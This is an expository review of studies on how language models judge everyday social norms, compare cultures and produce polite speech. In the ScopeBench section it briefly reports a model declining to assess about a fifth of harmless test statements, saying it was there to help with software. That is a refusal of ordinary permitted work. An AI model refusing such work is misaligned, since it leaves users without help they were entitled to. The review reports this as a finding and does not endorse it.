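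Three of the four models rated reading in church as less appropriate than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns, prayers and scripture, while these models applied a general idea of reading as a private activity that doesn't belong in a service. The same mistake may explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated reading in class as inappropriate, though students read there all the time. Both scenarios leave out what the person is reading, and people fill this in from what usually happens in that setting. GPT-5 apparently did so too, and rated reading in church as even more appropriate than people did.

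All four models rated mumbling at the movies as much less appropriate than people did. Mumbling is usually frowned on, but in a cinema it may be the most considerate way to speak to the person in the next seat. All four also rated kissing there as more appropriate than people did, perhaps because films and novels describe such kisses more often than their effect on the people sitting behind. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are guesses, but the mumbling error is what one would expect if the models were matching surface patterns and giving more weight to the word's usual associations than to the situation.

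Across all 555 scenarios, the models also tended to err in the same direction. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). A small part of this comes from sampling error in the human averages, which are estimates from about 40 people. If those 40 were unusually strict about a behaviour, all four models would look too lenient. But the typical sampling error is only about a third of a point, far too small to explain shared errors of two or three points. The models probably learned some of the same misleading associations from similar text. Because they share errors, asking a second model is a weaker check than asking a second person.

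### Better than people at what?

The claim that models beat individuals compares results from two different tasks. People gave their own rating of each scenario, while the models estimated the average of everyone's ratings. Estimating the average gave the models an advantage unrelated to understanding.

Suppose that people's ratings of singing on a bus follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. One person's rating then misses the mean by about 1.6 points on average, since the average distance from the mean of a bell curve is about 0.8 standard deviations. If we average the ratings of five people chosen at random, their individual leanings partly cancel out. The standard deviation falls to 2/√5, or about 0.9, and the average miss falls to about 0.7. The five-person average is therefore closer to the mean than most individual ratings are, even though none of the five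 has learned anything about buses or singing.

The example is invented, but the real ratings varied about as much. Strimling and colleagues report a standard error of 0.32 for a typical scenario with about 40 raters, which implies a standard deviation of about 2. On the same assumptions, GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 matches that of an average of five or six people's ratings, and Claude Sonnet 4's error of 0.87 matches that of three or four. A model trained on the writing of millions of people and asked for an average can be expected to perform like a small group. Individuals also use rating scales differently. Someone who rates everything a point lower than others do may know which behaviours are worse than others, but will be a point off on every scenario.

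Strimling and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that when people rate appropriateness, they report what they take the shared norm to be and not just their own taste, so each rating is already an estimate of the social standard. This is partly right, since someone who enjoys belching can still rate it 0 for a job interview. But the argument doesn't remove the advantage of averaging, because each person still gives only one estimate of the norm. The paper also cites research on pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others privately think, to show that social judgments involve guessing at other people's attitudes. But pluralistic ignorance also shows that a person's own view can differ from their guess about everyone else's.

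They also caution that predicting a group's average is different from having human-like social understanding, and that future studies should give people and models the same prediction task. Until someone does this, the result supports a narrower claim, that these models know roughly what Americans find appropriate in a wide range of everyday scenes, about as well as the combined judgment of a handful of Americans. It is disputed whether this shows that norms can be learned without experience.

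### Expert answer keys

Tests that psychologists use to assess people's social skills have produced similar results, and some of the same cautions apply. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, gave five chatbots a teamwork test with twelve difficult situations. For each one, the test-taker picks the best and worst of four possible actions. The answer key, based on ratings from 109 experts, was not publicly available, so the chatbots could not have looked it up.

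Scores could range from −24 to +24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, followed by the 2024 versions of Microsoft Copilot (17.5), you.com's assistant (16.8), ChatGPT (14.5) and Gemini (13.9). The human comparison group, 276 applicants for pilot training, averaged 14.2. Such applicants tend to do well on these tests. The top three chatbots scored higher than the applicants, while ChatGPT and Gemini scored about the same as them.

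The chatbots were less consistent than these scores suggest. Over ten runs, Gemini and you.com's assistant sometimes rated the same action best in one run and worst in another. In one situation, none of the five chatbots ever identified the best action, although 59% of the applicants did. All five systems have since been replaced, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The problem with the comparison remains, because the scoring key pools the ratings of 109 experts and so again favours whoever comes closest to the consensus.

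Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence. Test-takers judge what someone in a story feels or how best to handle a feeling. In one item, Surbhi starts a job where nobody is friendly, and the test-taker has to say what he should do. The models, tested in December 2024 and January 2025, were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

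The human figure comes from the studies in which the tests' developers first tried them out, mostly on students. In another part of their study, Schlegel and colleagues gave the original tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 people recruited online, who averaged about 62%. Compared with this group, the models' lead falls from 25 points to 19, which is still large.

The models had probably seen some of the items, since the full lists for three of the tests are available online. But memory can't explain the whole lead. On a fourth test, which covers regulating one's own emotions and whose items are under copyright, the models scored 86% against 56%, a wider margin than on any of the three public tests.

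That fourth test has a different problem. A model's score shows that it can identify which ways of coping psychologists consider healthy, whereas a person's score also reflects how that person copes. In one item, a boss complains about neglected work just after the test-taker has finished a big project, and the question is "What do you think?" Test-takers get credit for thinking about the client's praise, but not for thinking that the boss is always unfair. A person who answers honestly may admit to the second thought, but a model has no boss and can choose the thought that a psychologist would recommend.

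### Who may object, who is grateful, and what to do

Ratings and answer keys test judgments about whether behavior is appropriate. People also need to know whether it is their place to react when someone breaks a rule. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested models on this in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. They took 450 stories of norm violations from an existing collection, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear, and asked 871 Americans how the people around the rule-breaker would feel and what they would and should do.

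The answers depended heavily on closeness. People expected family and close friends to confront the offender in 35% of cases, but strangers in only 8%. They expected strangers to do nothing in 60% of cases, compared with 22% for family and close friends.

The six models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B. All of them predicted more punishment than people did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still favoured restraint. People also expected more shame or guilt than the models did among observers close to the offender, such as a brother. These feelings made up about 19% of the emotions people reported for close observers, compared with between 4% and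 11% in the models' answers.

Rai and colleagues conclude that the models lack the idea that a person's right to object depends on their relationship to the offender. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because the three commercial models and GPT-OSS-20B did predict more inaction from strangers. Their predictions seem to capture that strangers hold back, but not how much. The human answers, from at least three raters per story, are also predictions about imagined scenes. People tend to overestimate how often others enforce norms, and if these raters did too, the models' predictions are even further from real behaviour than from the raters' answers. Someone who asks a chatbot how the neighbours will react to a late party may therefore worry more than necessary.

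The people on either side of an act can also see it differently, and a verdict leaves this out. For *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 stories about favours on a Chinese university campus. In one, a student shares an umbrella with a deskmate when it starts to pour after class. Half of the 48 student participants read the stories as the recipient of the help and half as the helper. Among other things, both groups rated on a five-point scale how grateful the recipient would feel.

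Recipients put their gratitude at 4.16 on average, while givers guessed 3.41, a gap of about 0.76. The researchers then gave the same texts to twelve models, a larger and a smaller one from each of six companies:

- Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5
- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini
- Gemini 3.5 Flash and Flash-Lite
- DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash
- Qwen3.7 Max and Flash
- Doubao 2.1 Pro and Turbo

Their gaps ranged from 0.05 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.73 for Doubao 2.1 Pro, and eleven of the twelve were clearly smaller than the human gap.

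The models responded to how much the help was needed about as strongly as people did, or more so, but they responded much less than people to whose side they were on. Each story also had a version in which the help was urgent, such as a deskmate in a hurry, and one in which it was not needed. This difference changed people's gratitude ratings by 1.33 points and the models' by between 1.16 and 1.83. Chen and colleagues compared the models' average ratings with people's average ratings, so averaging gave the models no advantage here.

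Telling the models to answer as a Chinese university student only partly fixed the problem. It widened the gap by 0.10 on average, but the models had fallen short by 0.44. Models from Chinese companies did no better as a group than the others. Extended reasoning might have helped, but the researchers had switched it off.

How much the shortfall matters depends on what one wants from a model. The gap between people's answers suggests that givers underestimate how grateful recipients are, so a model that gives the same answer from both sides may still be right about the recipient. It might even reassure the umbrella's owner better than another umbrella owner could. But it would predict the owner's expectations poorly, and misunderstandings over favours often start with those expectations. Thick understanding includes what an act means to each participant, and most of these models grasped the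 favour better than they grasped the two people's views of it.

People who ask for advice seldom want a rating. Americans scored 37 behaviours from 0 to 9, including listening to music on headphones, but a score would not help a Danish man whose wife almost never takes hers off. She listens on the sofa with the family and in the garden with the children, who often have to speak to her twice. She says she can hear perfectly well, but he says that isn't the point and asks what he should do.

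His question is one of 3,023 used in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026). The questions come from a popular Danish radio programme in which guests, usually three, discuss listeners' problems. In February and March 2026, the researchers gave the dilemmas to several models as an ordinary user would, without answer options or any sign of a test. Another model then split each answer and each panel discussion into separate suggestions for or against an action. Gemma 3 27B matched up the suggestions that concerned the same action. Gemma was also one of the models tested, so its score may be slightly too high.

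The final score averages two measures. The first is the number of suggestions on which the model and the panel agree, divided by the total number they made. The second is how often they take the same side on suggestions that both mention. Mistral Small 3.2 came first with 0.568, followed by Gemma 3 27B (0.522), GPT-5 (0.521), Gemini 3 Flash (0.516) and the Danish model Odin Large (0.484). The differences between the middle three were too small to be meaningful.

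If a model and a panel made the same five suggestions, they would agree on five out of a total of ten, so the first measure would be 0.5 and the final score only 0.75. A score of 0.568 is therefore better than it looks, although it is hard to say how good without knowing how well a second panel would agree with the first. The first measure also penalises long answers, because every extra suggestion that the panel didn't make lowers the score. Mistral Small gave shorter answers than the larger Mistral Large 3, which tended to produce long lists of instructions. Mistral Small may therefore have come first partly because its answers were short, as well as because of its knowledge of Danish life.

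The method has other weaknesses. Two Danish annotators checked 300 of the extracted dilemmas and found a problem in about a quarter of them, most often a missing detail that could change the advice. The panellists, who are celebrities and politicians on an entertainment programme, may also avoid saying anything unpopular. Still, this study is closer than the others to what people use chatbots for, because the model has to work out for itself what the problem is and which remedies are worth suggesting.

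### Disagreement behind the average

An average rating of 5 can mean that everyone finds a behaviour so-so, or that half find it fine and half find it outrageous. A newcomer needs to know which, because only the second kind of behaviour will start an argument. Americans agreed closely about some behaviours and disagreed widely about others. The standard errors that Strimling and colleagues report range from 0.04 to 0.53, which with about 40 raters implies standard deviations from about 0.3 to over 3 on a ten-step scale. The models had to estimate only the mean, so a perfect score would not show that they could predict where Americans disagree.

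Some evidence suggests that models understate such disagreement. Rai and colleagues chose only stories that earlier annotators had judged negatively, yet their own raters found just 78% of them socially inappropriate. When they asked how strongly the people in the stories would feel, the human answers spread over the whole scale, while those of all six models clustered around the middle. Some of this narrowing is expected, as it was in the party game with clues like "early winter", but a user who sees only the middle answer won't learn that people disagree.

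When people disagree about a norm, a model's answers may also resemble some groups' views more than others'. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, gave eleven language models rules of thumb about social and moral behaviour and compared their answers with those of 100 human annotators. The models' answers were closer to those of younger people and people with higher incomes. With only 100 annotators, each age or income group was small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But a model can be close to the national average and still predict what younger, well-paid people find appropriate better than what older people on low incomes do.

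## Telling societies apart: norms compared across countries

A model could do well on American norms and still apply them to other countries. Telling societies apart is one of the five signs of competence listed earlier, and testing it requires ratings of the same behaviours from many countries. The largest such comparison so far suggests that models adjust their estimates between countries, but by less than half as much as they should, and often for the wrong countries.

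### 150 scenarios in 90 societies

Between July 2023 and May 2024, the Global Study of Everyday Norms surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies, using 41 translations of one questionnaire. The study combined 15 behaviours with ten situations to make 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party, bargaining in a restaurant or kissing in a public park. Participants rated scenarios on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each society's average for a scenario is typically based on about 54 ratings.

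Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared these averages with estimates from four models. For each combination of society and scenario, they asked the model five times what average rating people in that society would give. They tested GPT-5 first and found that it made societies look too similar and did better on behaviours that people consider vulgar. In April 2026, before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they registered the prediction that both patterns would recur, and both did in all three models.

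### Too similar, and in the wrong order

Eriksson and colleagues measured how well models estimate how much societies differ and which ones are stricter. For the first, they divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the surveyed averages. A ratio of 1 means the estimates vary as much as the surveyed norms do, and a lower ratio means they compress cultural differences. For the second, they correlated the model's estimates with the surveyed averages across societies, separately for each scenario. A model that halved every difference between societies would have a ratio of 0.5 but a perfect correlation.

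Here is an invented example, in which people in three societies rate eating on a bus.

| Society | Surveyed average | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The standard deviation is 0.6 for the surveyed averages and about 0.25 for the estimates, a ratio of about 0.42. The correlation is about 0.40 because the model correctly ranks C last but reverses A and B.

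Now suppose that people in all three societies rate cursing in a job interview at about −2, and that the model's estimates are also about −2. A test limited to society B would make the model look accurate, because it correctly rates eating on a bus as far more acceptable there than cursing in an interview. The same is true in A and C, so the errors appear only when the societies are compared with each other.

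The real results look much like this:

| Model | Spread between societies, relative to survey | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

Sampling error explains little of this. Averages from small samples make societies look more different than they are and weaken correlations, but after correcting for both effects, the ratios were still only 0.47 to 0.54 and the correlations 0.26 to 0.40. The ranking of the models is less informative than their overall level, because GPT-5 and Gemini reasoned before answering and the other two did not.

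Within a society, the models' estimates for different scenarios were 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out as people's averages. They exaggerated the differences between behaviors such as eating and cursing, so a general tendency toward moderate estimates doesn't explain why they understated the differences between societies such as Brazil and Japan.

In the United States, models had come closer to the average rating than nearly every individual did, but this result does not carry over to other societies. In the average society, Claude Opus 4.6 beat 82% of respondents on this measure, Gemini 58%, GPT-5 55% and GPT-5.4 46%. In the society where each model did worst, it beat between 2% and 17%. Part of the reason is that all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, GPT-5.4 by 0.64 points on average. That would lower their results even if they had the differences between scenarios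 exactly right.

### Why kissing is easier than talking

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models did well and badly on much the same behaviours.

The reason may have to do with why people disapprove of a behaviour. Survey participants also said what someone who disapproved of each behaviour would see as its main problem, for instance that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The more often they chose "vulgar" for a behaviour, the better the models told societies apart on it. Societies also disagree more about such behaviours, which leaves more to predict, but the relationship held after Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for that (partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54). How often participants chose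 "inconsiderate" had almost no relationship with accuracy.

They suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, which gives models more to learn from. This seems plausible, since travel guides warn couples against kissing in the street but hardly ever cover how people feel about reading a newspaper at the dinner table. One would also expect this pattern from a model that had stored what writers like to point out about foreign countries but little about how people there live.

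This evidence is limited, though, because vulgarity depends mostly on the behaviour, and the 150 scenarios covered only 15 behaviours. Kissing, flirting and cursing scored far higher on vulgarity than the other twelve, so the finding is close to a comparison between those three and the rest. The relationship held when the researchers removed any single behaviour from the GPT-5 data, but that check can't rule out that something else the three have in common explains the relationship.

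### Are richer countries easier?

All four models tended to make smaller errors for more developed societies. The correlation between a society's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index and a model's error ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. The obvious explanation is that models know rich countries better because more of their training text comes from those countries.

Two other features of the ratings weaken that reading. More developed societies tended to have norms closer to the world average, which are easier to guess. Their ratings also showed a wider gap between what people accept and what they reject. The models exaggerated this gap everywhere, so their estimates would tend to fit more developed societies better even without any particular knowledge of them. Adjusting for both features removed most of the link with development, and all of it for GPT-5.4.

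This doesn't show that the models are unbiased. Development and the spread of ratings are so closely correlated (r = 0.71) that a statistical adjustment can't cleanly separate their effects. The study therefore leaves open whether someone in Rwanda gets worse answers because the model has less information about Rwanda.

### Asking in the local language

The main test used English prompts, although participants had answered in local languages. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated part of it in the survey languages, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. Correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the change of language restored between 22% and 69% of the spread missing from the English results.

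Claude Opus 4.6's ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so more spread in a model's estimates doesn't necessarily reflect more knowledge. A model may use a rating scale differently in Polish and in Korean, which alone would make Poland and South Korea look different. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four languages, using a country's own language brought the estimated differences closer to the surveyed ones in two models but not in the other two.

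Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner comparison, because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Any difference in a model's estimates has to come from the name of the country. The slope measures how much of the surveyed differences between the two countries a model recovered, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning all. Slopes ran from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. None of the models predicted how the two countries' norms differed, at least on these scenarios. Language mattered more in tests of Persian politeness, described in a later section.

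### When the user doesn't name a country

Most people who ask a chatbot about manners don't first say where they live, so Eriksson and colleagues tested prompts that didn't name a society. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini then gave answers closest to their answers for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second.

These defaults matched each model's portrayal of American norms better than they matched American opinion. Among the 90 societies surveyed, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in how closely its norms matched the defaults. A user in Nairobi or Ohio who doesn't name a country may therefore get advice based on the model's portrayal of American norms rather than on what Americans think.

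The models were also poor at judging how norms had changed over time. An earlier survey, from 2000 to 2003, covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 societies, so the researchers asked the models for estimates for both periods. GPT-5 got the direction of change right for 52% of the scenarios, while always guessing that people had become more permissive would have scored 56%. Gemini did better, at 65%. Much of what GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 got right concerned listening to music on headphones, and without those scenarios their estimated changes were almost unrelated to the measured ones.

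### Missing knowledge, or a poor way of asking?

Eriksson and colleagues name three possible causes of compression but do not choose between them. The models may have little information about particular societies, they may have information that the prompt fails to bring out, or they may have roughly the right idea but translate it poorly into numbers.

Bad conversion into numbers can't fully explain the results. Shrinking every difference by the same factor would not change the correlations, which are also low. The ratios also changed little with a 0-to-100 scale, staying between 0.41 and 0.47.

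A similar flattening appeared in a task without ratings. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) compared questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote as if they came from those countries. On measures of style such as ambiguity and open-endedness, the standard deviation was 0.0785 for the human questions and 0.029 for the models' questions. This is only supporting evidence, because the study concerns curiosity rather than norms and the researchers had to machine-translate many of the human questions.

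There is better evidence that the way of asking matters. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 483 questions from an existing test called SafeWorld, in which a good answer should reflect a local norm. The paper's example is a request for sunscreen advice in a place with expectations about clothing. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, reflected at least one expected norm in 52.4% of its answers when it replied directly, and in 75.4% when it first listed the norms that applied and then answered with that list available. The model evidently had more relevant knowledge than it used when replying directly, although a list of norms is also bound to make an answer mention norms more often.

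The project's main aim was to train a separate model to write such lists. The trained model, with 9 billion parameters, raised the score to 76.8% and helped all fourteen models the researchers paired it with. Two people then scored the answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them. They gave the trained model 73% and an untrained version that had seen three examples 75%, so the training may have added little beyond the benefit of simply asking for the norms first.

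This evidence does not show that better prompting would undo the compression, since recalling that a country has a dress code is easier than estimating how strongly each of 90 societies holds such a norm. Missing knowledge and a failure to use the knowledge models have probably both contribute to the compression.

### How good is the yardstick?

The survey's participants were volunteers with an average age of 28, and about 70% were students. If students in a country differ from older people there, a model could be right about the country as a whole and still look wrong when compared with this survey.

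To check this, the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general, which raised its correlation with the students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30. The students' averages were also nearly identical to those of the full sample, which is unsurprising because students make up most of it. More reassuringly, the same participants' answers about belief in God, freedom of choice and gender equality matched nationally representative surveys fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. But those are broad values, and nobody has yet collected representative ratings of flirting or arguing on this scale.

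A more serious gap is the lack of a human baseline for comparing societies. The study didn't ask people in one country, such as Sweden, to estimate what people in the 89 others think of singing in a restaurant, so a correlation of 0.3 might be respectable by human standards. The study shows that these models are unreliable guides to how everyday norms differ between societies, but not whether they are worse than a well-travelled person.

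### Etiquette between people and etiquette for machines

Earlier tests asked models to judge whether someone's behaviour is acceptable. NormAd, which Rao and colleagues published in 2025, does this with about 2,600 items on the etiquette of 75 countries. One of its norms is that a guest in Egypt should leave a little food on the plate, as a sign of abundance and of appreciation for the host. Such judgements can show whether a model knows this rule, but not whether it underestimates how far Egypt differs from other countries, because that is a matter of degree. NormAd's scores are for an earlier generation of models, but other researchers still use its list of norms.

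Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, turned that list into a test of open conversation. They point out that a chatbot can go wrong by giving bad advice about a norm or by breaking the norm itself. With the Egyptian plate, it can only give a guest bad advice, because it doesn't eat. But it can break NormAd's Canadian norm against bringing up a person's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited. People may also expect different behavior from machines than from each other, such as more deference.

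For each norm, the researchers generated forty prompts, half of which named the country. Some described a user who was already breaking the norm, and others tempted the model to break it. They ran the test on three models in May and June 2025, with these shares of violations:

| Model | Norms between people: country not named | Country named | Norms for talking with an AI: country not named | Country named |
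|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country helped Gemini give better advice about norms between people but changed little else. All three models broke fewer norms from Western countries, such as Sweden and the United States, than from China or South Korea.

These figures are provisional because a language model decided both which norms were relevant and whether an answer broke them, and no person checked its decisions. When a prompt didn't name the country, this judge model may have penalised an answer for breaking a norm that nothing in the prompt indicated would apply. The distinction between the two types of norm is still worth keeping, because most tests cover only norms between people.

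### Whom does a rule cover?

Knowing a social norm includes knowing who it applies to. In China, for example, people avoid sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice because it recalls a funeral rite. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPEBENCH*, tested 21 models for three errors: applying a local norm like this one to everyone (inflation), assigning it to the wrong country (displacement), and treating a universal norm, such as the ban on torture, as a local custom (deflation). They used 2,348 norms from 49 countries and 975 that they classed as universal, mostly from ethics datasets and human-rights treaties.

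When the models had to label each norm as universal or specific, none inflated more than 8% of the specific norms. Deflation ranged from 0.2% of the universal norms for Llama 4 Scout to 70% for GPT-4.1. The researchers then took one country at a time and asked whether the norm was specifically tied to it. Deflation almost vanished, but inflation rose to as much as 33%.

The scoring produces part of this reversal, which Liang and colleagues treat as a finding about the models. In the one-country format, a "yes" for any wrong country counts as inflation, but a model that assigns a norm to two countries is far from treating it as universal. The second "yes" may even be correct, since Japanese diners also avoid upright chopsticks. The scores also depend on a model's general tendency to answer "yes". Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest inflation, at 3%, but it also rejected the correct country 78%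 of the time, compared with 34% for Llama 4 Maverick, which had the highest inflation.

In the last part of the test, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements that each misstated the scope of a norm, and the models had to judge whether each was accurate. GPT-5.5 also graded the replies, counting one as "harmful" if it accepted the mistake or added another, even if it would hurt no one. The share of harmful replies ranged from 29% for o3-mini to 51% for DeepSeek-V3, excluding Claude Haiku 4.5. That model declined to assess a fifth of the statements, often replying that it was there to help with software.

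Accuracy at labelling norms was almost uncorrelated with these rates (r = 0.09). The six models that labelled at least 97% of the norms correctly still gave harmful replies to between 40% and 42% of the statements. A model that understood whom a norm covers should apply that knowledge even when the question changes, so this counts against treating high labelling scores as evidence of understanding.

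The strength of this evidence depends on the statements used. The models did worst on statements that presented a universal norm as local, accepting between 44% and 87% of them. Suppose one such statement said that Swedes consider it wrong to torture prisoners. This is true, so a model that called the statement accurate would miss only the implication that people elsewhere see nothing wrong with torture. There is no human baseline for this part. On the labelling task, two annotators working on 100 of the norms reached 94%, slightly below the best model.

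### What a country label leaves out

All of these tests use countries to represent cultures. Cheng and colleagues call this a practical proxy and note that a culture can also be much larger or smaller than a country. ScopeBench has 388 norms for Indonesia and four for Iran, and each set is applied to a whole population, including rural and urban, devout and secular, and old and young people.

For a typical scenario, the averages of the 90 societies have a standard deviation of around 0.6 points. The individual American ratings in the previous section had a standard deviation of about 2 on a ten-step scale, which is equivalent to about 1.1 on the scale used here. The comparison is rough because the scenarios are not the same, but people within one country probably differ from each other nearly twice as much as the countries' averages do, so even a perfect estimate of the national average would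 often be wrong about the person asking.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a system that recites national norms can reinforce stereotypes and turn a common practice into an obligation. They recommend letting users explain their circumstances, dispute a norm and reject advice based on it. Reciting the dress code doesn't help a Saudi user who already knows it and wants to wear what she likes on the beach.

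Dividing norms into universal and local also leaves some out. Liang and colleagues discarded nearly a quarter of their candidate norms because fewer than two of three annotators accepted the proposed label. Many of these concerned hospitality or respect for family, values that people in most places share but express differently. An Egyptian guest who leaves some food and a guest elsewhere who clears the plate may both be thanking the host. A model that has stored these as two separate rules could pass a test on each without recognizing that both can express thanks.

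## Polite speech that models write, compared with what people write

Recognising politeness is easier than producing it. Most people can tell that "Could I possibly borrow your ladder?" is more polite than "Lend me your ladder", but the person asking also has to decide how polite to be. In most of the tests so far, the model only had to judge a remark or behaviour that someone else had written or described. A model that writes its own remark has no options to choose from, and several replies may be equally good.

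Researchers compare what models write with what people write in the same situation. Readers preferred polite feedback written by some 2024 models to that written by people. Models are also lenient with users who have behaved badly, though researchers disagree about how much of this leniency is a fault.

### What a polite speaker weighs

John has just given a presentation and asks Chris, who knows a lot about presentations, how it was. Chris would give it 0 out of 3 hearts. "It was bad" would be accurate and "It was amazing" would be kind, but people in his position often say "It wasn't terrible". Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite speech emerges from competing social goals*, explained this with a mathematical model of a speaker who has three goals: to inform the listener, to make him feel good, and to come across as both honest and kind. The speaker gives each possible remark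 *w* a utility, a score for how well it serves these goals when the true rating is *s*:

U(w) = ω₁ · ln P(s | w) + ω₂ · E[V | w] + ω₃ · ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

- **ln P(s | w)** measures information. P(s | w) is the probability that the listener gives to the true rating after hearing the remark. Its logarithm is 0 if he is certain of the truth and falls steeply as he comes to think the truth unlikely.
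- **E[V | w]** measures kindness. It is how good the listener will feel on average, given the ratings he now thinks likely.
- **ln P(φ | w)** measures self-presentation. φ (phi) is the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants the listener to see in him, and P(φ | w) is the probability that the listener gives to that mix.
- **C(w)** is the effort of making the remark, which is higher for longer ones.
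- **ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃** are weights for how much the speaker cares about each goal.

Here are some invented numbers for Chris's choice, with kindness measured simply as the number of hearts John expects.

| Remark | Chance John gives to 0 hearts | Hearts John expects | Chance John gives to Chris being honest and kind | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was bad" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
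| "It was amazing" | 0.01 | 2.80 | 0.10 | 0 |

If Chris gives each goal a weight of one third, "It wasn't terrible" scores (−1.61 + 1.30 − 0.92) / 3 − 0.20, or −0.61. The same calculation with other weights gives these utilities:

| What Chris cares about | "It was bad" | "It wasn't terrible" | "It was amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing John | **−0.69** | −1.81 | −4.61 |
| Making John feel good | 0.55 | 1.10 | **2.80** |
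| Both, equally | **−0.07** | −0.35 | −0.90 |
| Both, and appearing so | −0.82 | **−0.61** | −1.37 |

With these numbers, Chris says "It wasn't terrible" only when he cares about how he comes across as well as about being honest and kind. The roundabout wording shows John that he is trying to be gentle. Yoon and colleagues found that the full model predicted people's choices better than versions with only some of the goals.

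In the model, the probability that a speaker picks a remark is proportional to e^(αU), where U is the remark's utility and α sets how strongly the speaker favours remarks with higher utility. Speakers therefore don't always pick the best remark. With all three goals and an α of 5, Chris would say "It wasn't terrible" about 73% of the time and "It was bad" about 26% of the time.

### Choosing from eight remarks

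In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins gave Yoon and colleagues' scenarios to eleven language models. Each scenario described a performance, such as a song or a presentation, along with the speaker's true opinion of it, rated in hearts, and the speaker's goal: to be informative, kind, or both. Each model chose from eight remarks that combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". It answered each scenario 30 times, and the researchers correlated how often it chose each remark with how often people had.

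| Model | Correlation with people | Same model without instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Larger models generally did better, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than the mid-sized Mixtral. The smallest models often failed to give one of the eight answers, so their scores partly reflect trouble with the format. Instruction training raised scores by at most 0.07, which suggests the larger models had learned most of this ability from predicting text.

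The better models also reproduced the pattern that Yoon and colleagues set out to explain. When a performance deserved 0 hearts and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, Llama 3.3 70B, like people, preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad".

But in the same situation, people divided their answers among several remarks, while a model usually gave the same one nearly every time. Zhao and Hawkins tried to get more variety by changing the description of the speaker, for example to an Asian man from Boston with 19 years of teaching experience, but this had little effect. Such uniformity could spoil the politeness. "It wasn't terrible" spares John's feelings only as long as it leaves him some doubt, and if a chatbot said it about every dreadful presentation and no others, regular users would soon learn what it meant.

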